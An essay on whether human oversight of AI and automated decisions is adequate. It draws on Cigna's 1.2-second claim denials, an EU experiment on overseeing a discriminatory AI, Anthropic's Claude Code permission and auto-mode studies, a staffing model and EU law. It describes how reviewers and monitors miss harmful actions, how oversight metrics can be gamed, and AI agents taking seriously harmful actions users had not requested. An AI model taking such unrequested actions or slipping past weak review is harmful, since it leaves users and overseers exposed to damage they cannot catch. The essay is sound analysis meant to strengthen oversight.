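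### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether Cigna considers the treatment necessary for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Internal documents showed that these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

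Those two speeds don't quite agree, since 50 denials at 1.2 seconds each would take a minute. But even the slower speed, 1.2 seconds, leaves almost no time to read a claim. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. In 100 hours, the doctors could have read 3,000 of the claims, or 1%, for two minutes each, with no time left for the rest.

The next table shows how many doctors a slower review would have needed. (It uses the earlier estimate of 1,460 reviewer-hours a year, or 243 in two months.)

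| Time per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 21 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 103 |

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At the average speed, that would take about an hour per working day. Two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. If the 300,000 denials are from the same two months, these three doctors signed most of them.

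Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would require hiring many more medical directors. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The estimated savings were roughly $135 per denial, probably less than a proper review would have cost.

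Cigna disputes the report. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims in the process are paid automatically, and that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims. It also says the process uses no AI or algorithms, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. According to Becker's (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*), the company describes this as individual review and says it sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time.

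Cigna's percentages are consistent with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims in the process, about five million claims went through it in two months. Cigna would then have handled more than 30 million claims in total, which is plausible for a company with 18 million members. But no doctor needed to see the other 94% of claims in the process. The dispute is about how closely doctors looked at the 6%, and Cigna didn't address the 1.2 seconds in its reply.

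Cigna could reasonably defend the software by arguing that comparing codes takes no medical judgement, so a doctor doesn't need long, but that would also mean the doctor's signature adds nothing.

In some cases a doctor who opened the file could have improved the decision. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial, so appeals would leave most mistakes undiscovered.

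ProPublica reported that a member of Congress, in a letter to Cigna about PxDx, cited a group of denials, about 80% of which were reversed. Those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, which is a different process, so the 80% isn't an error rate for PxDx.

#### The lawsuits

Patients in California have sued Cigna, alleging that it denied claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (plaintiffs' statement in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case, including the claims for denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs amend those claims and allowed the lawsuit to continue (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge also accepted that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that Cigna's PxDx process had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet,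 *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). It can be hard for outsiders to prove even which process handled a claim.

Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month both sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date. It also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. The California court has yet to decide whether the doctors' sign-off was a real review.

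### What a 2% override rate can mean

Cigna's reply doesn't include how often its doctors overrode PxDx and paid a claim that the software had marked for denial. Even that figure would be ambiguous, because reviewers may override few proposals either because the system makes few mistakes or because they don't notice the mistakes it makes. The override rate mixes the two:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

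The error rate is the share of the system's proposals that are faulty. The false alarm rate is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer overrides.

Here are two AI systems that propose insurance payments, each with its own reviewers. (The numbers are invented.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty proposals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Faulty proposals that reviewers override | 180 | 150 |
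| Correct proposals that reviewers override | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 15% |
| Faulty proposals that go through | 20 | 850 |

A 2% override rate is about right for System A, because 2% of its proposals are faulty and reviewers catch nearly all of them. The same rate for System B should alarm the company, but the company can't see the difference in its ordinary records, which list only 10,000 proposals and 200 overrides for each system.

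Planting errors in the review queue distinguishes the two. If each company plants 20, A's reviewers will catch about 18 and B's about three. Experts can then check how many of the 200 overrides were justified and divide that number by the detection rate to estimate the total number of faulty proposals. For B, that is 150 ÷ 0.15 = 1,000. Twenty planted errors are enough to tell A from B but not to estimate the total reliably, since reviewers who catch three out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. A reliable estimate would take several hundred planted errors, and they would have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones.

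A falling override rate has the same ambiguity. If it drops from 5% to 2% after a software update, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have started to trust it too much.

### Professionals who overrode good and bad advice alike

A high override rate isn't proof of good oversight either. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals oversee an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first collected data on about 500 "applicants" in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI systems on the results. Some used gender and nationality to predict performance (the "generic" AI), and others ignored both (the "fair" AI).

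In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had no AI, a third had the generic AI and a third had the fair AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, when ignoring the AI entirely would have led to 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The next table compares the performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the AI recommended. (The figures are averages, in correct sums for human resources and units repaid for banking.)

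| | Chosen without AI | Chosen with AI | Recommended by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources, generic AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Human resources, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Banking, generic AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Banking, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The professionals did no better than chance, with or without AI. The AI's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers tested the AI only on applicants who were in its training data.

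These overseers went against the strongest advice 45% of the time, but their overrides didn't stop the discrimination. Override rate alone would therefore make them look like a more effective check than they were. The generic AI favoured Germans, and professionals who used it chose Italians less often than those without AI did. The evidence on gender is less clear. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while the generic AI favoured men and shifted its users' choices towards men. The 2024 conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that this produced discrimination against women, while the results chapter of the 2025 report describes it as a reduction in discrimination against men.

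Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals partly overrode the AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences.

Reviewing applicants one pair at a time is also a poor way to find discrimination. A single decision to hire a German over an Italian may be defensible, and the bias becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. A company can look for it by monitoring the totals, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, or by giving different reviewers the same application with a different nationality on it.

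Asking reviewers how much they rely on AI doesn't help much. In the experiment, professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than the others. They also rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair, even though the researchers had explained the difference.

The stakes were a few euros and nobody lost a real job, so the professionals may have been less careful than at work. They also got no feedback on their choices, which those interviewed afterwards saw as a problem. The experiment had no planted errors and did not measure fatigue or time pressure.

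### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has tested human review both when errors are rare and when sessions are long. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command on their computer. In *auto mode*, software instead checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers had changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no damage.

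The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many times the two disagreed, and the other cells of this table can be calculated from that number.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

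If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The testers and auto mode seem to have missed some of the same commands, much like moderators who follow the same misleading guideline.

Testers' attention also seems to have faded during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the testers who reached the fiftieth.

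Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people whose own files were at risk might look more closely. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment, and a checker that blocks too much can easily reach a high detection rate. Still, even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands at work, they would miss most of them.

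Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an AI model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two for different kinds of work.

### Approving every step or stepping in when needed

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the approval rate alone wouldn't be enough to establish it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, and users went from catching 13.6% of those to catching all of them, the approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

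The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users can easily reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. But the gap suggests that people pay more attention when deciding what they want than when judging one command after many others.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

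Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared new users with experienced ones. Among new users, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By the time users had completed 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that Claude does before handing back to the user.)

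Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in "only when needed". That can be sensible, because someone who isn't answering a prompt every minute has time to follow what the agent is doing overall. But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time of the study, so some users may just have changed a setting that never suited them.

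The less reassuring interpretation is that people check less as they get used to the agent. According to a section headline in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users "don't intervene much more often" despite giving the agent more freedom. The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% may overstate how much more they intervene. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise when people switch to automatic approval, even if they paid no more attention.

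Turns may also contain more actions when nobody has to approve each one. If, hypothetically, a new user's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 20, the new user interrupts once per 200 actions and the experienced user once per 222.

Both interpretations are probably true of some users, and the data can't show which is more common. To find out, Anthropic could plant dangerous actions in automatically approved sessions and count how many users interrupt in time. The August experiment suggests that people who stop approving each command give up a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that stepping in when needed is a stronger one. Claude's longest stretches of work before stopping have also grown from under 25 minutes to over 45, and users who are away from their computers can't intervene.

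On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval only after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. People will therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those will be difficult, so approval rates from before and after the change won't be comparable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

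### How the measures can mislead

A very short time per decision can show that nobody read the item, but a reviewer who took a long time may have been doing something else. Speed can also come from skill, since a moderator who has seen the same scam many times may recognise it in a second. A company can check this by comparing reviewers' speed with the share of planted errors they catch. If fast reviewers catch as large a share as slow ones, their speed probably comes from skill.

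An average doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. Someone who spends two seconds on each of 95 obvious items and 82 seconds on each of five difficult ones averages six seconds. Someone who spends six seconds on every item has the same average, but can't have read the difficult ones properly. Publishing separate times for easy and difficult items is therefore better. When a reviewer signs 50 decisions with one click, time per decision isn't a meaningful measure.

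Planted errors work only if reviewers can't recognise them. Reviewers may notice that test cases always come from new accounts or contain cruder mistakes than real cases do, and they may warn each other. Frequent tests can also make people more alert than usual. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 items a day and one in 1,000 is faulty, so she sees a real error about every two days. If the company adds five planted errors a day, she sees 11 times as many errors. Her detection rate will probably be higher than before the tests began.

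Planting one error per reviewer per week avoids most of this. A team of 60 would then get about 260 test cases a month, enough to measure the team's detection rate but not to rank its members. The company should also vary when the errors appear, since reviewers who catch most of them early in a shift may catch few at the end.

Even a good set of planted errors covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. A useful test at Cigna would be an invented claim whose codes don't match but whose medical file justifies the treatment. A doctor who signs denials without opening the file would fail it every time. But the test wouldn't detect mistakes in the claims that the software pays automatically.

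Any of these measures becomes less informative once someone's pay depends on it. Reviewers with a minimum time per decision can leave each item open while they do something else. Those with a target of 5% overrides can reach it by rejecting harmless proposals, and those with a target for catching planted errors have a reason to swap tips on spotting them. Volume targets are at least as harmful. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and the moderators in India with 1,500 items per shift learned to skip items that took a long time to review. A company can make gaming harder by not announcing targets for these measures and by having experts recheck a random sample of approved items, which reviewers can't prepare for.

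## Judging whether the oversight of an AI deployment is adequate

A company defending its oversight of an AI system may cite a single fact, such as "we have 40 reviewers", and leave the listener to conclude that the oversight is adequate. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on six unstated premises, each of which the company can test.

| Premise | Measure that tests it |
|---|---|
| The reviewers work on this system | Reviewer-hours spent on this system |
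| They are on duty when the system needs them | People on duty at each hour of the week, next to the number of alerts at that hour |
| They have time for each case | Utilisation (reviewer-hours needed divided by those available) and the longest waits |
| The right cases reach them | Coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer |
| They notice what is wrong | Detection rate on planted errors |
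| They can stop the harm in time | Time from a harmful action to someone stopping it, next to the time until the damage is permanent |

A company can usually test the first three premises with records it already has, such as timesheets and the log of alerts. The other three require deliberate tests. For example, to find out whether its reviewers notice errors, a company has to plant some in their queue, because timesheets don't show this.

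Even with all six measurements, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A miss rate of one mistake in ten may be fine for an agent that sorts support emails but far too high for one that can delete medical records. The company should set this limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it can call any result adequate.

### Forty reviewers and 2,500 alerts

Suppose an online shop runs AI agents that issue refunds and change customers' account details. (The numbers here are invented.) The agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, such as giving a thief control of a customer's account. Monitoring software raises 2,500 alerts a day, including at weekends. Each review takes four minutes, and a second person rechecks a fifth of the alerts.

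The shop has 40 full-time reviewers. At eight hours each, they seem to offer 320 hours a day. But if each works 235 days a year and reviews for six hours of each working day, the daily average is much lower:

40 × 235 × 6 ÷ 365 = 155 reviewer-hours

The 2,500 alerts and 500 second reviews, at 4 minutes each, need 200 reviewer-hours (3,000 × 4 ÷ 60). Utilisation is therefore 129%, so the team can handle only 77% of the alerts. Calculating with 320 hours would give a comfortable 63% utilisation.

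If the software flags 70% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 80% of those they see, a team that reviewed every flagged action would catch 56% of harmful actions (0.7 × 0.8). This team reviews only 77% of flagged actions, so it catches about 43% (0.7 × 0.77 × 0.8). The next table shows what happens to the day's 100 harmful actions.

| | With a cleared queue | With 155 reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|
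| The software doesn't flag the action | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody reviews the alert | 0 | 16 |
| The reviewer doesn't recognise the harm | 14 | 11 |
| The reviewer catches it | 56 | 43 |

The 43% is right if the unreviewed alerts are a random sample. If reviewers start with the alerts that look most dangerous, the ones they never reach might include only 5% of the flagged harmful actions, and the team would catch 53% of all harmful actions. If they skip slow cases to meet a target, as some moderators in India did, the unreviewed alerts could include half of the flagged harmful actions, and the team would catch only 28%.

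The detection rate of 80% may also be too high. Only 70 of the 2,500 alerts are about harmful actions, so a reviewer sees about 35 false alarms for each real problem. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw in the middle of ordinary work. At that detection rate, the shop's reviewers would catch 7% of harmful actions.

Reviewers may catch a harmful action too late to undo it. About 570 alerts are left unreviewed each day. If reviewers always take the oldest alert first, after a month they have a backlog of 17,000 and are looking at actions from about seven days ago. By then, a thief has probably emptied an account. Taking the newest alerts first would let reviewers stop more harm in time, but they would never get to some of the older ones.

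A manager could easily miss the shortage if the team works only on weekdays. On an average weekday, 36 of the 40 reviewers are present and supply 216 hours, slightly more than that day's alerts need. The backlog comes from the weekend, when 5,000 alerts arrive and no reviewers are working.

The shop could respond in several ways.

| Change | Harmful actions that get through per day |
|---|---|
| None | 57 |
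| Hire 12 more reviewers | 44 |
| Stop second reviews, assuming reviewers still recognise 80% | 48 |
| Train reviewers to recognise 90% instead of 80% | 51 |
| Improve the software to flag 90% instead of 70%, with the same number of alerts | 44 |
| Run 23% fewer agents | 34 |

Better software prevents as much harm here as 12 more reviewers would. The new reviewers would have no spare time, so alerts would still wait a long time after a busy day. Keeping utilisation at 80% would take 65 reviewers in total, 25 more than the shop now has.

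Running fewer agents prevents the most harm because it reduces the number of harmful actions and shortens the queue. But the shop loses almost a quarter of the agents' work, which is presumably why a company would rather hire reviewers. If the shop can't find enough reviewers, it can still make its oversight adequate by running fewer agents.

### What the law requires

European law has several rules on human oversight. They mostly concern the overseers' competence and authority and the quality of their work, and don't specify how many overseers are required.

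The EU AI Act's strictest oversight rules are for *high-risk* systems, such as those used for recruitment, credit checks and health insurance pricing. An amendment postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have a separate rule. The shop's agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

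*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are close to the premises that reviewers notice errors and can stop harm.

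Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for AI systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The article doesn't set a minimum time for each review, so two employees could confirm 1,000 matches in an eight-hour day if each spent about 29 seconds on every match.

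Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise their own resources as they choose. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time for each case, though the article doesn't mention time. Companies tend to answer this requirement with an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart can show who is responsible, but it is even less useful than a headcount for judging whether they have time to do the work.

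Newer guidance still doesn't specify a staffing level. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, and that guidelines on compliance will follow. In November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification guidance as a draft.

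Under the draft guidelines, a company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, this is because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the conditions a high-risk system has to meet.

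Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, companies should give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The word "appropriate" again doesn't specify an amount.

#### Data protection and complaints

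Data protection law has a stricter test of what counts as human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

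Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites guidance on what makes human involvement "meaningful". A joint working party of the EU's data protection authorities said it should be more than a token gesture. It said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator also said reviewers should play an active part. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per claim, are very unlikely to have met these standards, though European law didn't apply to them.

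A standard that requires reviewers to consider the relevant data implies a minimum number of reviewers once the number of cases is known. If considering the data takes five minutes per case, a company that makes 10,000 decisions a month needs 833 hours of review a month, or about seven full-time reviewers if each spends 120 hours a month reviewing. A company with only two reviewers would have to explain how they consider the data in every case.

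Online platforms have a similar obligation when users complain about moderation. Article 20 of the DSA requires them to handle complaints in a timely, diligent, non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and platforms can't rely solely on automation to make them. But the article doesn't limit how many complaints each person may supervise, and the template platforms use to report their number of moderators under the DSA doesn't set a minimum.

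A legal deadline can affect staffing more directly. The EU's regulation on terrorist content generally gives platforms one hour to remove a post after a national authority orders them to. An order can arrive on a Sunday night, so a platform that relies on people to carry it out needs someone on duty or on call at all times. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about 4.7 employees.

### A minimum disclosure

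Companies could publish a few figures that let readers check the six premises. The next table shows what the online shop might report, and where an auditor could look for confirmation. (The last figure is also invented.)

| What to disclose | The shop's answer | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-hours per day on this system, with contractors listed separately | 155, all from employees | Timesheets, payroll and contractors' invoices |
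| Alerts per day and the share reviewed | 2,500, of which 77% | The alert log |
| Average number of reviewers per alert | 1.2 | The names attached to each decision |
| Typical and longest waits before review, including the worst week | About seven days after a month | Times in the alert log |
| Share of harmful actions that the software flags | 70%, from 200 test actions | New test actions that the company hasn't seen |
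| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | 80%, from 250 planted errors | Planting different errors |
| Share of caught actions that reviewers stop before lasting damage | 10% | Payment and account records |

A company should report any change to its definitions or alert threshold, since either can change the figures even if oversight stays the same. If people approve agents' actions in advance instead of reviewing alerts, the company can report the number of approval requests and the time per decision.

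Publishing the number of tests lets readers judge how precise the results are. With 200 test actions, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With 250 planted errors, a result of 80% has a margin of about five points. Reviewing those 250 errors at four minutes each takes less than 17 reviewer-hours, about a tenth of the team's work in one day, which is too little time to justify not knowing the detection rate.

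Some details should go only to auditors and regulators. If the shop published how many people were on duty at each hour, a thief could choose the hour with the fewest. The exact alert threshold and the test cases should stay confidential for the same reason.

### What an outside auditor could verify

In the United States, a state law or a company's own commitment may call for an outside audit. How much the auditor can verify depends on what the company has to let them see and do.

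An auditor who can only read policies and interview managers can check that the company has named its reviewers, trained them and given them authority to stop the system. These checks roughly cover what Article 26 requires on paper. With the alert log and timesheets, the auditor can also calculate how many alerts people review and how long alerts wait for review. But even complete logs don't show which harmful actions the software missed or whether the reviewers would notice one.

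To find out how many harmful actions the software misses, the auditor needs permission to run tests. Checking a random sample of the actions that the software didn't flag is a good start, but it works badly when harm is rare. The shop has about 30 unflagged harmful actions among almost a million, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Finding none would still be consistent with as many as 300 a day. Test actions are more efficient, provided they resemble real ones, because the auditor already knows which are harmful.

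An auditor could also simulate a dangerous action without warning and measure how long someone takes to stop the agent. A weekend test would show that the shop has nobody on duty then.

Companies need to keep oversight records until the audit. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control them, so an auditor who comes once a year could find that half the year's logs have been deleted. These logs record what the system did but may not show who reviewed an alert or for how long, so an audit agreement should require companies to keep records of those reviews too.

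Anyone reading an audit law or commitment should check whether the auditor can place their own tests, see raw logs and publish unfavourable results. Without those powers, a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick one who asks only for the policies. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment, perhaps just when the results become embarrassing.

### Outcomes, automation and gaming

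Critics could object that oversight should be judged by how much harm the system causes, and that all this measures only effort. They would say that a company with few reviewers and no accidents has better oversight than one with many reviewers and frequent disasters. I agree that the amount of harm should take priority where someone can count it reliably. The Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, could justify fewer readings because researchers counted the cancers that doctors found later.

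For many AI systems, the company knows mainly about the harm its reviewers catch. If the shop's detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, its reviewers would record 22 harmful actions a day instead of 43, and the system would appear safer. Customers would complain about some of the harmful actions that reviewers missed, but often only after losing money.

Outcomes are also weak evidence of the risk of rare disasters. A system that causes one every ten years on average has a 90% chance of a year without one, and a system that causes one every five years has an 82% chance. A year without a disaster therefore hardly distinguishes the two. Tests of the software and reviewers can reveal a weakness before the first disaster.

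A company may also object that good automation needs fewer people. That is often true, which is a reason not to set a minimum number of reviewers for all systems. If better software halved the shop's alerts without missing more harmful actions, the workload would fall to 100 reviewer-hours a day. The existing team could then clear the queue, and 33 reviewers would be enough to keep utilisation at 80%.

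To make this case, the company has to show that the software still flags as many harmful actions as before. It should also remeasure the time people spend on each alert. If the software has learned to dismiss the easy alerts, the remaining ones may take eight minutes each instead of four, which would keep the workload at 200 hours. Someone also has to be on duty for emergencies, even if people rarely have to intervene.

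The objection that the measure can be gamed is harder to answer. Suppose the shop has to publish the share of alerts it reviews. It could raise the software's alert threshold until there are only 1,900 alerts a day, which the team can just manage to review. The published share would rise from 77% to 100%. But if the software then flags only half of the harmful actions, the team would catch 40 a day instead of 43.

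Making the shop publish the share of harmful actions that the software flags would expose this trick, because that share would drop from 70% to 50%. Other measures also work better in pairs. Reviewers who rush to shorten the queue will probably catch fewer planted errors, and a company that gives them much more time per alert will have longer waits unless it hires more reviewers. Gaming both figures at once is harder, but a company could still plant errors that are too easy to catch, so auditors should write some of the tests themselves.

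### Green's objection to human oversight

Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, raises the more basic objection that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In his paper, he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws.

The first is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Several of the studies described earlier support this, including the European experiment in which professionals overrode good and bad advice alike. Time pressure makes the task harder. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers of algorithms "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

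The second flaw follows from the first. A government agency can introduce a faulty or controversial algorithm and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all by pointing to the person who checks its output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame that person. Green therefore thinks the policies create a false sense of security.

Better staffing would answer only part of this objection, because Green argues that even ideal oversight can legitimise a system that nobody should use. For example, an algorithm might select people for welfare fraud investigations partly by nationality. All six premises could be true of this system, and its reviewers could have plenty of time and catch every error in applying its rules, but the rules would still be unfair.

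Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would track when its staff overrode it.

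I think this is the right order. The tests in the minimum disclosure can provide some of the evidence Green asks for, if the company runs them in a trial before launch. A company that hasn't run them shouldn't offer its reviewers as a reason to trust the system. The Commission's draft guidelines apply a limited version of this idea, since under them adding a reviewer doesn't move a system out of the high-risk category.

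Green's proposal is harder to apply to private companies. No public body approves an online shop's refund agents, and asking voters about every such system would be absurd. A regulator could instead demand the evidence for high-risk systems. For other systems, business customers and insurers could ask for it before signing a contract.

Green's argument also doesn't give a company that already runs a system a good reason to dismiss its reviewers. The shop's team catches 43 harmful actions a day, even if it catches most of them too late. The shop should keep the team while it asks whether an AI agent should be able to hand over a customer's account at all, which is the kind of question Green thinks human oversight lets institutions avoid.
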